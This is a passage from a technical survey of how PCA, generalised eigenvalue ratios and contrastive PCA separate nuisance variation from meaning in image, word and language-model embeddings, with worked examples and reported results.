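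If $n$ and $c$ are not perpendicular, deleting the nuisance also deletes some content. If the angle between them is $\theta$, projecting out $n$ leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the squared length of any difference along $c$, which is 75% at 60°, 25% at 30° and nothing at 0°. PCA can't return both directions, because its components are always perpendicular. The overlap was severe in Kirti and Zylberberg's ordinary blood-cell network, where most of the movement lay within the class-carrying directions.

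Later components may fail these conditions even when the first one meets them. People often keep enough components to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. Under mild augmentation, colour and texture together cover 89%, so a 95% rule would also include the next component, shape.

### Near ties and changes of scale

A component need not line up with any single factor. For two coordinates with variances $a > b$ and covariance $e$, the first component lies at an angle $\theta$ from the first axis, where

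$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{a-b}$$

When the two variances are close, the denominator is small, so even a slight covariance turns the component a long way. Suppose moderate crops give shape a variance of 1.9, colour has a variance of 2, and the measured covariance between them is 0.05. Then $\tan 2\theta = 0.1/0.1 = 1$, and the first component lies 22.5° away from the colour axis. If the variance of shape were 0.5, the same covariance would turn the component by only 1.9°.

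Chance alone could produce that covariance. For independent, normally distributed movements, the typical error in a covariance estimated from $N$ deviations is about $\sqrt{ab/N}$, or 0.05 with 1,500 deviations. Deleting the tilted component would remove 15% of the squared distance between two birds that differ only in shape and leave 15% of each squared colour shift.

More data reduces accidental covariance, but PCA still cannot separate two axes with exactly equal variance, because every direction in their plane then has the same variance. Judging components with nearly equal variances as a group is therefore safer, as is running PCA separately on the colour shifts and the crops.

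The ranking also depends on the units of the coordinates, because multiplying a coordinate by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. Under strong crops, doubling the colour coordinate raises its variance from 2 to 8, and colour overtakes shape. The embeddings still contain the same information, and a linear classifier can compensate by halving its weight on colour. But rotating the coordinates changes no lengths or angles, so PCA finds the same directions.

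The result of standardising, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, depends on which standard deviation one uses. Using the standard deviations of the displacements gives shape, colour and texture a variance of 1 each, which removes the ranking. Using the standard deviations between photographs gives shape a variance of 0.33 and colour a variance of 2, which amounts to comparing $S_a$ with $S_b$. Anyone who rescales the embeddings before PCA also has to project in the rescaled coordinates, since a direction perpendicular to the content there may not be perpendicular to it in the original coordinates.

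### Lighting in photographs of faces

Face recognition was an early case where the leading components captured a nuisance. The eigenface method, popular in the 1990s, treated every pixel as a coordinate, ran PCA on a collection of face photographs and compared new faces along the leading components. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, objected that these components retain the variation due to lighting. They cited earlier work that found that changes in lighting and viewing direction almost always alter an image of a face more than a change of person does.

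Some people had suggested discarding the first three components, and the physics of light helps to explain why three. For a matte surface without shadows, the brightness at a point $p$ is

$$E(p) = a(p)\, n(p)^\top s$$

where $a(p)$ is the share of light that the surface reflects there, $n(p)$ is the direction it faces, and $s$ is a vector of three numbers for the direction and strength of the light. Since the brightness is linear in $s$, all pictures of one face from a fixed viewpoint lie in a three-dimensional space. But $a$ and $n$ belong to the face, so another face has a different three-dimensional space, and the first three components of a mixed collection can only be a compromise between them. Belhumeur and colleagues accordingly thought it unlikely that the leading components held lighting alone, and warned that discarding them might lose information about identity.

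They tested the idea on 330 photographs of five people under systematically varied light, and on 160 photographs of sixteen people with varied lighting, expressions and glasses. They compared the leading components with the same number of components taken after skipping the first three. They also tested their own method, Fisherfaces, which uses the identity labels to find directions that separate people while discounting differences between pictures of the same person.

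| Test | Error with leading components | Error without the first three | Error with Fisherfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with frontal light, testing with light 45° off | 41.5% | 27.7% | 4.6% |
| Training with frontal and extreme light, testing at 45° | 33.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Sixteen people, closely cropped faces | 24.4% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

Discarding the three leading components, without using labels, helped each time, so in these collections those components did more harm than good. Fisherfaces still did better, and the gap shows how much a method gains from knowing which pictures show the same person. The collections were small, and the researchers made no claim about much larger ones.

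The next task was to decide whether a person was wearing glasses, using 36 photographs, half of them with glasses. PCA produces the same components whatever the task, and ten of them gave an error rate of 52.6%, which is no better than guessing. Fisherfaces used the new labels and had an error rate of 5.3% with a single direction.

Another of their results resembles the case of the background that never moves. The Fisherface error on the sixteen people fell from 7.3% with close crops to 0.6% with photographs that included the outline of the head and part of the background. But each person had sat for a single session in front of a simple background, so the pictures of one person showed no changes in hairstyle or background that would have led the method to discount the outline. The researchers expected much worse results if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied, perhaps worse than with the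 close crops.

*AugmentedPCA* (Carson, Talbot and Carlson, 2022) later found that lighting also dominated the leading components in a larger collection, 411 photographs of 38 people in which the light moved from side to side. When the pictures were rebuilt from those components and arranged on a two-dimensional map, they grouped almost exclusively by the side on which the shadow fell. Still, a classifier using 100 of the components identified the right person 70% of the time, so the components also held information about identity.

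Carson and colleagues then added a penalty to PCA for components that predict the angle of the light. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy at naming people rose to 82%. This supports the view that lighting was interfering with recognition, but their method used the angle of the light for every picture, including the test pictures, and plain PCA does not use that information.

Their main example, on gene activity in 801 tumours, is less clear-cut. The two leading components identified the type of cancer, out of five, with 71% accuracy, while components chosen with the help of the labels reached 92%. Deleting the largest variation between tumours as nuisance would therefore have removed a good deal of information about cancer type, even though that variation was not the best guide to it.

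### Components within one class

When all the images share a class, PCA can no longer put the difference between classes first. It finds groups of images within the class instead. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used this to search ImageNet for spurious features. They took the 2,048 numbers in a network's last layer before the output, which the network multiplies by a set of weights $w_k$ and adds up to get its score for class $k$. Before running PCA on the training images of a class, they multiplied each number by its weight:

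$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This deliberately changes the scale, so that a coordinate with no influence on the class has zero variance and one with a large weight counts for more. It also lets one split the class score exactly into a constant and a contribution from each component.

For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the largest variance. For each component, they generated an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase that component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. For each of these, a person looked at the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and maps of the regions responsible, and marked the component as spurious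 if all three pointed mainly to something other than the class object. Screening the 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the choices, 322 components in 230 classes remained.

That is about 3% of the 10,000 components inspected. Some of the others may also be spurious, since the criteria were strict, but large variance within a class was clearly a poor indicator of a spurious feature on its own. The spurious features also had no fixed place in the ranking. Graffiti was the first component for freight cars, a bird feeder was the second for hummingbirds, and eucalyptus and other plants were the third for koalas. The feeder was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%. No number in the analysis distinguishes such a component from one that captures a group of pictures of the bird itself, so a person has to inspect the components.

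Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their choices on photographs that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four networks classified pictures of feeders with no hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some in which bees sat on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and measured how well networks separated them from real pictures of the class, where 1 is perfect. The network used for the search scored 0.630. Removing the positive contributions of the marked components raised its score to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Transferring the correction to stronger networks gave smaller gains, such as from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5.

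Their correction changes only the score of the affected class, which is safer than removing a direction from every embedding. For example, the network wrongly treats jets of water as evidence of a fireboat, but many pictures of fountains also contain them. Reducing the fireboat score does not change the fountain score, whereas removing the water direction might make fountains harder to recognise.

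Pooling the classes gives a less useful ranking. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on ResNet-50 embeddings of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 60.2% with the full embeddings and 51.3% with only the first 20 principal components, while overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.7%. They note that the leading components of the original embeddings usually contain spurious features.

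Darbinyan and colleagues then trained a linear encoder to store information about the bird and the background in separate parts of its output, using labels for both. Keeping the leading components had done harm before this step, but keeping the first 20 components of the bird part now raised worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7%. They attribute the gain to the encoder having shrunk the spurious directions within that part, so that most of the remaining variance came from the bird.

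### Word vectors

The best-known case of deleting leading components comes from language processing. A word vector is an embedding of a single word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the vectors in each collection they examined share a large common vector, and that after subtracting it, a few directions out of 300 still hold much of the variation. The first two components largely tracked word frequency. They proposed subtracting the mean and projecting out about one component for every hundred dimensions. This method applies PCA to the embeddings themselves, without augmentation, so the only evidence that the leading directions are nuisance directions is what they encode.

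Suppose the first coordinate of a three-dimensional embedding holds word frequency and the other two hold meaning. A common word and its rare synonym might have the vectors (4, 3, 0) and (−4, 3, 0). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is (−16 + 9)/25 = −0.28. Two unrelated common words, (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), have a similarity of 0.64. Deleting the first coordinate changes the similarity to 1 for the synonyms and 0 for the unrelated words, which matches their meanings.

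Mu and Viswanath removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, two widely used collections of word vectors. They compared the similarities between vectors with human ratings of words and sentences, and also tested how well the vectors completed analogies such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to Texas". These are some of their scores, on scales where 100 is perfect:

| Task | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
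|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of rare words | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| Similarity of words in RG65 | 76.08 | 78.34 | 76.96 | 74.36 |
| Analogies | 72.93 | 73.44 | 76.89 | 77.15 |
| Similarity of sentences | 60.88 | 61.45 | 49.19 | 56.76 |

The gains were largest for GloVe on rare words and sentences. They were small on analogies, which Mu and Viswanath explain by noting that solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, and this already cancels much of what the vectors share. GloVe lost 2.6 points on RG65, an old set of 65 word pairs, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. In text classification, most of the neural networks they trained did better with the processed vectors. A few did worse, even though the researchers tried removing between zero and four components and reported the best result, which favours the processed vectors.

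Others have since questioned the premise for deleting these components. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) states that deleting them helps with word similarity because word frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning. But word frequency would be relevant to judging whether a text is easy to read.

Raunak and Gupta (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, report that this kind of removal was counter-productive in sentence classification and machine translation. They also found no correlation between how much grammatical information a component holds and how much variance it explains. If so, a component's variance does not indicate how much grammatical information one loses by deleting it. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), which classifies job descriptions,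 also suggests keeping the leading components and discarding the smallest ones instead, because accuracy rose significantly over the first ten.

PCA also gives no obvious point at which to stop removing components. *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) removed the leading components from GloVe and then used PCA to reduce the vectors from 300 dimensions to 150. A few components still explained a disproportionate share of the variance, so the paper removed the leading ones again. But PCA always produces a leading component, so a component's rank alone cannot justify another round of removal.

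Work on gender bias shows that even the right component may hold only part of the unwanted information. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) removed principal components of gender-related variation from three collections of word vectors. Deleting the first component brought a direct measure of gender bias close to zero in all three. A second measure, which tests for stereotyped associations between groups of words, improved more slowly and sometimes worsened as more components were deleted. Each further deletion also distorted the vectors more.

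### Documents and language models

The first principal component of a set of document embeddings can be an obvious nuisance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found that the first component of embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French split them into two clear clusters by language, which is a nuisance when grouping the summaries by legal subject. The paper also found that a method for erasing a known factor, such as language, helped more when the first component explained more of the variance. The method uses labels for that factor, so it does not depend on the first component being the right one.

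A single component can also hold content at one end and style at the other. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) ran PCA on the vocabulary of four books. Military words in *War and Peace* and river words in *Great Expectations* were at one end of the second component. Colloquial words such as "really", "yourself" and "feel" were at the other end in every novel. Someone who looked only at the colloquial end might mistake the component for a difference in tone, and deleting it would also remove information about the book's subject.

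The number of components removed matters in language models too. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at one layer stripped the formatting from a model's response to a multiple-choice question, leaving a direct answer. Removing the top three made the model write a rationale for each option and assess whether it was valid. The paper concludes that the first component mostly captures surface formatting. One example can't show that this holds generally, but the difference between removing one component and removing three is a reason to inspect the output after each removal.

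Another option is to run PCA on inputs chosen to lack the content of interest. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) looked for directions that represent 23 emotions in a language model. The researchers generated 250 emotionally neutral stories, found the components that explained half of the variance among them, and projected those components out of each emotion direction. They reasoned that variation among neutral stories cannot be variation in emotion. On new stories, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, where chance would give 12th. This result is compared only with chance, not with the directions before projection, so it does not show how much the projection contributed. The approach also assumes that neutral stories vary only along directions that do not represent emotion. If neutral stories about funerals and weddings differ along the same direction as sadness and joy,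 the projection will weaken the emotion directions it was meant to isolate.

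## Comparing harmless changes with changes of meaning

With strong crops, PCA ranked the bird's shape as the leading nuisance direction, and the displacements alone did not show that shape identifies the species. A second set of edits that deliberately change the answer can show this.

Suppose that someone replaces the bird in each photograph with one of another species and leaves the setting alone. The covariance of these displacements is the meaning-changing covariance, $S_c$. With some invented variances for the replacements, the four axes compare as follows:

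| Axis | Variance under strong crops and recolouring | Variance under a change of species | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Colour cast | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Texture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | undefined |

By this ratio, colour cast is the best candidate for removal and shape is the worst. The comparison also reduces the harm from rare failures, such as the one crop in twenty that gave the content axis a variance of 5. If replacing the object moves the embedding 10 units along that axis every time, the axis has a meaning-changing variance of 100 and a ratio of 20, so it is safe from removal despite the bad crops.

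### From a ratio to an eigenvalue problem

In a real network nobody knows the axes beforehand, so one has to search every direction $v$ for high and low values of

$$R(v) = \frac{v^\top S_c\, v}{v^\top S_a\, v}$$

Doubling the length of $v$ multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so the ratio depends only on the direction. One can therefore fix the denominator at 1 and maximise the numerator. The standard way to maximise under a constraint is to add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$:

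$$L = v^\top S_c\, v + \lambda\,(1 - v^\top S_a\, v)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero, so $2S_c v - 2\lambda S_a v = 0$, and

$$S_c\, v = \lambda\, S_a\, v$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which has $S_a$ where an ordinary one has the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ gives $v^\top S_c v = \lambda\, v^\top S_a v$, so each eigenvalue is the ratio for its eigenvector. The largest and smallest eigenvalues are the highest and lowest ratios that any direction can have.

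Wang, Chen and Giannakis (2017), in *DPCA*, derive the problem in this way for comparing any two datasets, and show that whitening followed by ordinary PCA gives the same answer. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until harmless changes move the embeddings equally far in every direction. PCA is then run on the meaning-changing displacements in the new space.

Rescaling a coordinate multiplies both of its variances by the same number, so the ratio, unlike the ranking in plain PCA, does not depend on the coordinates' units.

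An edit that changes the meaning of a sentence nearly always changes its wording too. If it causes the same surface movement as a harmless edit, plus an independent movement with covariance $M$ that comes from the meaning, then $S_c = S_a + M$ and

$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{v^\top M v}{v^\top S_a v}$$

*An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) uses this model to interpret the ratio as a signal-to-noise ratio plus one. Under the model, a change of meaning adds no variance along a direction whose eigenvalue is 1.

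### A worked example

Take two dimensions, with

$$S_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_c = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the values of $\lambda$ for which $S_c - \lambda S_a$ has determinant zero:

$$(5-2\lambda)(2-2\lambda) - (1-\lambda)^2 = (1-\lambda)(9-3\lambda) = 0$$

The generalized eigenvalues are 3 and 1. For $\lambda = 3$, the equation $(S_c - 3S_a)v = 0$ gives $v = (2, -1)$. For $\lambda = 1$, it gives $v = (0, 1)$.

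The two matrices differ only in their first entry, so a change of meaning adds 3 units of variance along the first axis and none along the second. The best direction is (2, −1) rather than (1, 0) because harmless edits tend to move both coordinates together. The second coordinate holds no meaning, but it helps predict the harmless movement in the first, so subtracting half of it from the first cancels some of that movement.

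Plain PCA of $S_a$ would delete (1, 1), where harmless edits have their largest variance, 3. That direction also carries 4.5 of the 7 units of meaning-changing variance. These are the results of three possible choices:

| Choice | Direction left | Harmless variance | Meaning-changing variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete (1, 1), as PCA would | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Delete (0, 1), the lowest ratio | (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
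| Keep (2, −1), the highest ratio | (2, −1) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3 |

A perpendicular projection that deletes the direction with the lowest ratio, (0, 1), leaves (1, 0) rather than the direction with the highest ratio, (2, −1). The lowest- and highest-ratio directions are not perpendicular, since their ordinary dot product is −1. Only their product weighted by harmless variance, $v_1^\top S_a v_2$, is zero. To get the ratio of 3, one has to project onto (2, −1), which means deleting (1, 2).

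Deleting (0, 1) leaves twice as much meaning-changing variance as PCA does, but the ratio is no better. The ratio matters more for a classifier that uses only the remaining coordinate, because the classifier can rescale that coordinate but can't remove the noise in it.

### Directions with no measured movement

The ratio breaks down where $S_a$ is zero. With ten harmless edits and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, $S_a$ has zero variance in at least 4,086 dimensions, and any meaning-changing movement there, however small, gives an infinite ratio. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix:

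$$S_c\, v = \lambda\,(S_a + \epsilon I)\, v$$

The term adds a small variance $\epsilon$ to the movement that harmless edits cause along every direction. The size of $\epsilon$ can change which direction has the higher ratio. For example, ten harmless edits might happen to cause no movement along a direction where the meaning-changing edits cause a variance of only 0.01. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that direction's ratio is 100, far above the 3 for (2, −1) in the worked example. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its ratio is 0.1, while the ratio for (2, −1) falls only to 2.8.

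Golkar and colleagues write the denominator as $(1-\beta)I + \beta S_a$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0$ the method is plain PCA of the meaning-changing displacements, and at $\beta = 1$ it maximises the pure ratio. In between, it maximises the ratio we would get if the harmless displacements also contained random noise of variance $(1-\beta)/\beta$ in every direction. In the worked example, noise of variance 1 changes the best direction from (2, −1) to about (4.4, −1). As the noise increases, the best direction approaches (3.3, 1), the first principal component of $S_c$.

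Unlike in plain PCA, adding a multiple of the identity changes the directions here. Trying several values of $\epsilon$ shows which directions keep a high ratio on edits not used in the calculation. The units matter again, because the added noise is the same size in every coordinate.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

Contrastive PCA compares the same two matrices by subtraction. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, proposed it for finding patterns in one dataset, the target, that are weak in another, the background. With meaning-changing displacements as the target and harmless ones as the background, it finds the direction of length one that maximises

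$$v^\top S_c\, v - \alpha\, v^\top S_a\, v$$

The answer is the leading eigenvector of $S_c - \alpha S_a$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for harmless movement. In the worked example, the choice of $\alpha$ has these effects:

| $\alpha$ | First direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.3, 1) | 2.1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (3.3, −1) | 2.9 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| very large | (1, −1) | 2.5 |

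The two methods agree at $\alpha = 3$. Wang, Chen and Giannakis prove that the methods always agree when $\alpha$ equals the largest generalised eigenvalue, but finding that eigenvalue requires solving the ratio problem.

Abid and colleagues try 40 values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1,000, group those that give similar results, and show the user one plot from each of a few groups rather than recommending a single value. They also prove that, as $\alpha$ varies, the first direction passes through every direction for which no other has both more variance in the target and less in the background. These directions are all reasonable compromises between the two aims, and maximizing the ratio selects one of them.

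Contrastive PCA is sensitive to $\alpha$. A person looking for patterns may prefer to compare plots for several values, but an automatic procedure has to use one. Golkar and colleagues tested both methods on 5,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 laid over natural photographs, with plain photographs as the background. The ratio method separated the digits over a much wider range of its parameter, $\beta$. In contrastive PCA, giving the background matrix more weight than the target matrix often works better in practice, even though equal weights would recover the signal exactly if the target were simply signal plus background noise. Golkar and colleagues know of no theory that explains why.

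A result from Abid and colleagues suggests that harmless edits may be useful even when they are imperfect. The researchers laid 0s and 1s over pictures of grass, and contrastive PCA separated the two digits using other pictures of grass as the background data. Pictures of bicycles or sky worked about as well, so the background data did not have to match the unwanted variation exactly.

### Relatives that use class labels

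Linear discriminant analysis solves the same eigenvalue problem with class labels instead of edits. The covariance between class averages replaces $S_c$, and the covariance within classes replaces $S_a$. The Fisherfaces method used this analysis to tell people's faces apart despite changes in lighting.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Discriminant Analysis for i-vector Based Robust Speaker Recognition*, applied this method to voices. They described each short recording by 600 numbers and learned the directions from 4,000 speakers with 40 recordings each. When they compared recordings by the angle between their vectors, keeping the best 400 directions lowered the error rate from 7.29% to 6.28%, keeping 300 lowered it to 5.89%, and keeping 200 lowered it to 5.53%. They report more errors with 100 or 500. Discarding low-ratio directions therefore helped until too many were removed,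 and the eigenvalue problem does not determine how many to keep. With a probabilistic scoring method that already models variation between and within speakers, the same step did not help (4.96% before and 5.0% after).

With $C$ classes, there are at most $C - 1$ useful directions. A similar limit applies to edits, so ten meaning-changing edits of a sentence can reveal at most ten directions of meaning.

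Within-class covariance normalisation uses only the denominator. *Generalized Linear Kernels for One-Versus-All Classification* measures the similarity of two voice vectors as $x_1^\top R\, x_2$ and chooses the matrix $R$ to minimise upper bounds on the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Under certain conditions, this gives $R = W^{-1}$, where $W$ is the expected within-class covariance. This is the whitening step described above, without the PCA that follows it.

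Nuisance attribute projection, the method from speaker recognition that deletes channel directions, starts from the same matrix. Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007) point out in *NAP and WCCN* that the two techniques differ in what they do with its eigenvectors. With the $S_a$ of the worked example, the projection deletes everything along (1, 1). Normalisation divides the squared length along (1, 1) by 3 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so a later classifier can still recover whatever (1, 1) contained. Normalisation is therefore the gentler choice when no meaning-changing data exist. It still requires inverting a large matrix. Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2006) handled this in *Within-class covariance normalization for SVM-based speaker recognition* by normalising only within a small set of principal components and appending the rest of each vector, scaled by a weight.

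Researchers have begun to use similar eigenvalue problems to study language models. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) reworked a method that uses no labels to look for a direction representing whether a sentence is true. Their version optimises a relative measure of consistency. It performed about as well as the original but did not depend on a random starting point, as the original did.

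### A test on nine language models

Dasgupta and colleagues ran the fullest test of the ratio on harmless and meaning-changing edits. They built 57,400 sentences in 1,400 groups, covering 13 subject areas. Each group has an original sentence, 20 paraphrases, 10 edits that change a detail and 10 that change the topic. In one group, the original is a question about the official language of France. One paraphrase is a question about which language has official status there, one change of detail replaces the language with the currency, and one change of topic is a question about the longest river in South America.

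They ran the sentences through nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. They used half of the edits in each group, the discovery set, to compute $S_a$ and $S_c$ and to choose layers, and kept the other half, the validation set, for the tests. Both sets contain edits of the same original sentence, so the tests show whether the directions hold for new edits of that sentence, but not whether they hold for new sentences.

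For each group and layer, they solved the regularised problem and kept the 32 directions with the highest ratios, which corresponds to keeping (2, −1) in the worked example. They replaced these with mutually perpendicular directions that span the same subspace, and defined the nuisance part as everything perpendicular to that subspace. They avoided building a nuisance subspace from the lowest-ranked eigenvectors, which may be unstable in so many dimensions. The largest eigenvalues generally grew with depth, and the middle and late layers separated meaning from wording most clearly.

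The first test took the difference between the average embeddings of two groups and measured how much of its squared length fell in the nuisance part. In the groups they report, the share was between 1% and 2.3% for all nine models. For a Llama model, they compared the ratio with two alternatives that kept the same number of directions:

| Layer | Ratio method | Contrastive PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
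| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.8% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from using both kinds of edit, and the rest comes from dividing instead of subtracting. The comparison with PCA does not test deleting the leading directions of harmless movement, because the researchers ran PCA on the original sentences and both kinds of edit together and kept the leading components. Their PCA figures also differ between tables. At layer 8 of the Llama model, one table gives 52% and another 89%, though the methods rank in the same order in both.

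The methods ranked in the same order on sentences where wording and meaning are hard to separate, such as those about a man "with a telescope", who may be holding it or be seen through it. At layer 3, the share in the nuisance part averaged 2.3% with the ratio, 7.2% with contrastive PCA and 11.7% with PCA.

The researchers also used the kept part of the embeddings to identify which model had produced them. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 95.5% with the ratio, 89.3% with contrastive PCA and 86.1% with PCA. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), the figures were 94.2%, 87.5% and 84.0%. These results show that the kept directions are distinctive of each model, but they are only indirect evidence that the method separates meaning from wording, because distinctive directions need not carry meaning.

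### Swapping components between sentences

The swaps are a more direct test. Dasgupta and colleagues took the vector at the last token of an original sentence, replaced either its kept part or its nuisance part with that of another sentence, the donor, and let the model continue from there. They measured the change in the model's predictions for the next token by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The ranges below cover the nine models:

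| Donor sentence | Kept part swapped | Nuisance part swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Same group, different meaning | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Another group | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.11 |

In the middle column, as one would hope, swapping the kept part between paraphrases hardly affects the predictions, and the effect grows as the donor's meaning differs more from the original. In another 200 examples that required combining two facts, such as the town where a person lives and the country that town is in, swapping the kept part again changed the predictions much more than swapping the nuisance part (0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.06 to 0.08).

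The last column shows the main caveat, which is that swapping the nuisance part also changes the output. Between paraphrases, this swap has about three times as much effect as swapping the kept part, and its effect is similar whether the donor is a paraphrase or has another meaning. The researchers conclude that the nuisance part mixes surface form with some leftover meaning, and that the method separates only the dominant directions.

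The worked example shows that some meaning can end up in the nuisance part even when both covariances are known exactly. Keeping (2, −1) assigns (1, 2) to the nuisance part. Of the 3 units of variance that come purely from meaning, 2.4 lie along (2, −1) and 0.6, or a fifth, lie along (1, 2).

Wording may also legitimately affect the next token, since the text after a question differs from the text after a command. Neither explanation accounts for the bottom right figure. Swapping in the nuisance part of a donor from another group changed the predictions less than swapping in a paraphrase's, even though that donor differs in both wording and meaning.

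The results were much the same whether the researchers kept 1, 10 or 32 directions. This may be partly because a discovery set contains only ten meaning-changing edits. $S_c$ therefore has at most ten directions with any variance, so at least 22 of the 32 kept directions must have a ratio of zero. The discovery data doesn't determine which zero-ratio directions to keep.

Each of the 1,400 groups also has its own subspace for each model and layer. Dasgupta and colleagues claim only that the pattern repeats from group to group, not that one projection works for every sentence. Pooling the groups into a single projection could blur the directions. If harmless edits move one group along (1, 0) and another equally far along (0, 1), the pooled $S_a$ is the same in every direction, so the denominator no longer helps distinguish between directions. Anyone processing arbitrary text would have to test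 a pooled projection separately or make new edits for each kind of input.

### What the edits have to cover

The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply the changes of meaning. Recolouring a photograph takes one line of code, but replacing a bird with another species without changing anything else takes skill or a capable image generator. The sentence dataset needed 28,000 meaning-changing edits as well as 28,000 paraphrases. It is also synthetic, and the researchers have not yet tested it systematically against natural, multilingual or very long texts.

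*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared the effects of paraphrases, changes of meaning, and superficial edits matched to the changes of meaning. In the later layers, the changes of meaning had more effect than the matched edits, but the paraphrases also had a strong effect, sometimes larger than that of the changes of meaning. The edits mixed content with surface form, so the paper does not treat the comparison as isolating meaning.

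A ratio of 1 is an unreliable dividing line because a paraphrase that rebuilds a whole sentence may cause more surface movement than an edit that replaces one word, and then $S_c$ no longer equals $S_a$ plus an additional term. The overall size of the edits does not affect the ranking, since doubling every meaning-changing displacement multiplies all the eigenvalues by four and leaves the directions unchanged. The kinds of edit do affect it, so it helps to use matched pairs. If the change of meaning replaces "capital" with "currency", its harmless partner should also replace a single word, with a synonym.

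A worse problem arises when the meaning-changing edits never vary some part of the content that the task needs. For example, a task might depend on how certain a claim is, while the edits change only its subject. If the paraphrases occasionally drop a "may", the variance along the certainty direction could be 0.5 for paraphrases but only 0.1 for changes of subject, which keep the hedges. The ratio of meaning-changing to harmless variance is then only 0.2, which makes certainty look like a good direction to delete.

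The between-input covariance $S_b$ can replace the edits that change meaning, and estimating it requires only a varied collection of inputs. It tends to make the opposite mistake, treating nuisance as content, because inputs also differ in ways that do not matter. In the bird photographs, the background has a variance of 6 between pictures and never changes under augmentation. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its ratio is 6/0.1 = 60, compared with 9/3.1, or about 2.9, for shape, so the background appears to be the most valuable content. With the species replacements as $S_c$, the background has a ratio of 0/0.1 = 0 and appears to be the strongest nuisance. The harmless edits never tested this direction in either case, so it helps to check both variances as well as their ratio, and to leave a direction alone when its harmless variance is close to zero.

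Large edits can also dominate $S_c$. If a change of topic moves a sentence's embedding five times as far as a change of detail, it counts 25 times as much. As with harmless alterations, the solution is to compute a separate matrix for each kind of edit, such as changes to subject, number, negation or certainty. One can then protect any direction that has a high ratio for at least one kind of content the task needs.

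## Removing nuisance directions

A direction is a candidate for removal if its ratio of meaning-changing to harmless movement is low. The simplest option is to project it out, but one can also weaken it, subtract an average shift, train a linear correction, or retrain the encoder so that harmless changes no longer move the embedding.

### Five ways to change an embedding

| Method | Corrected embedding | What it assumes |
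|---|---|---|
| Projection | $z - VV^\top z$ | The same directions carry the nuisance for every input, and the task needs nothing that lies along them |
| Shrinkage | $z - VDV^\top z$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1 | The same directions carry the nuisance for every input, but they may also carry some content |
| Mean shift | $z - \mu$ | The alteration adds nearly the same vector to every embedding, and one knows which embeddings it has affected |
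| Linear correction | $z + Lz + b$ | One linear formula can work out the movement from the position of the shifted embedding |
| Retraining | $g_{\text{new}}(x)$ | One can change the encoder's weights and has training examples of the nuisance |

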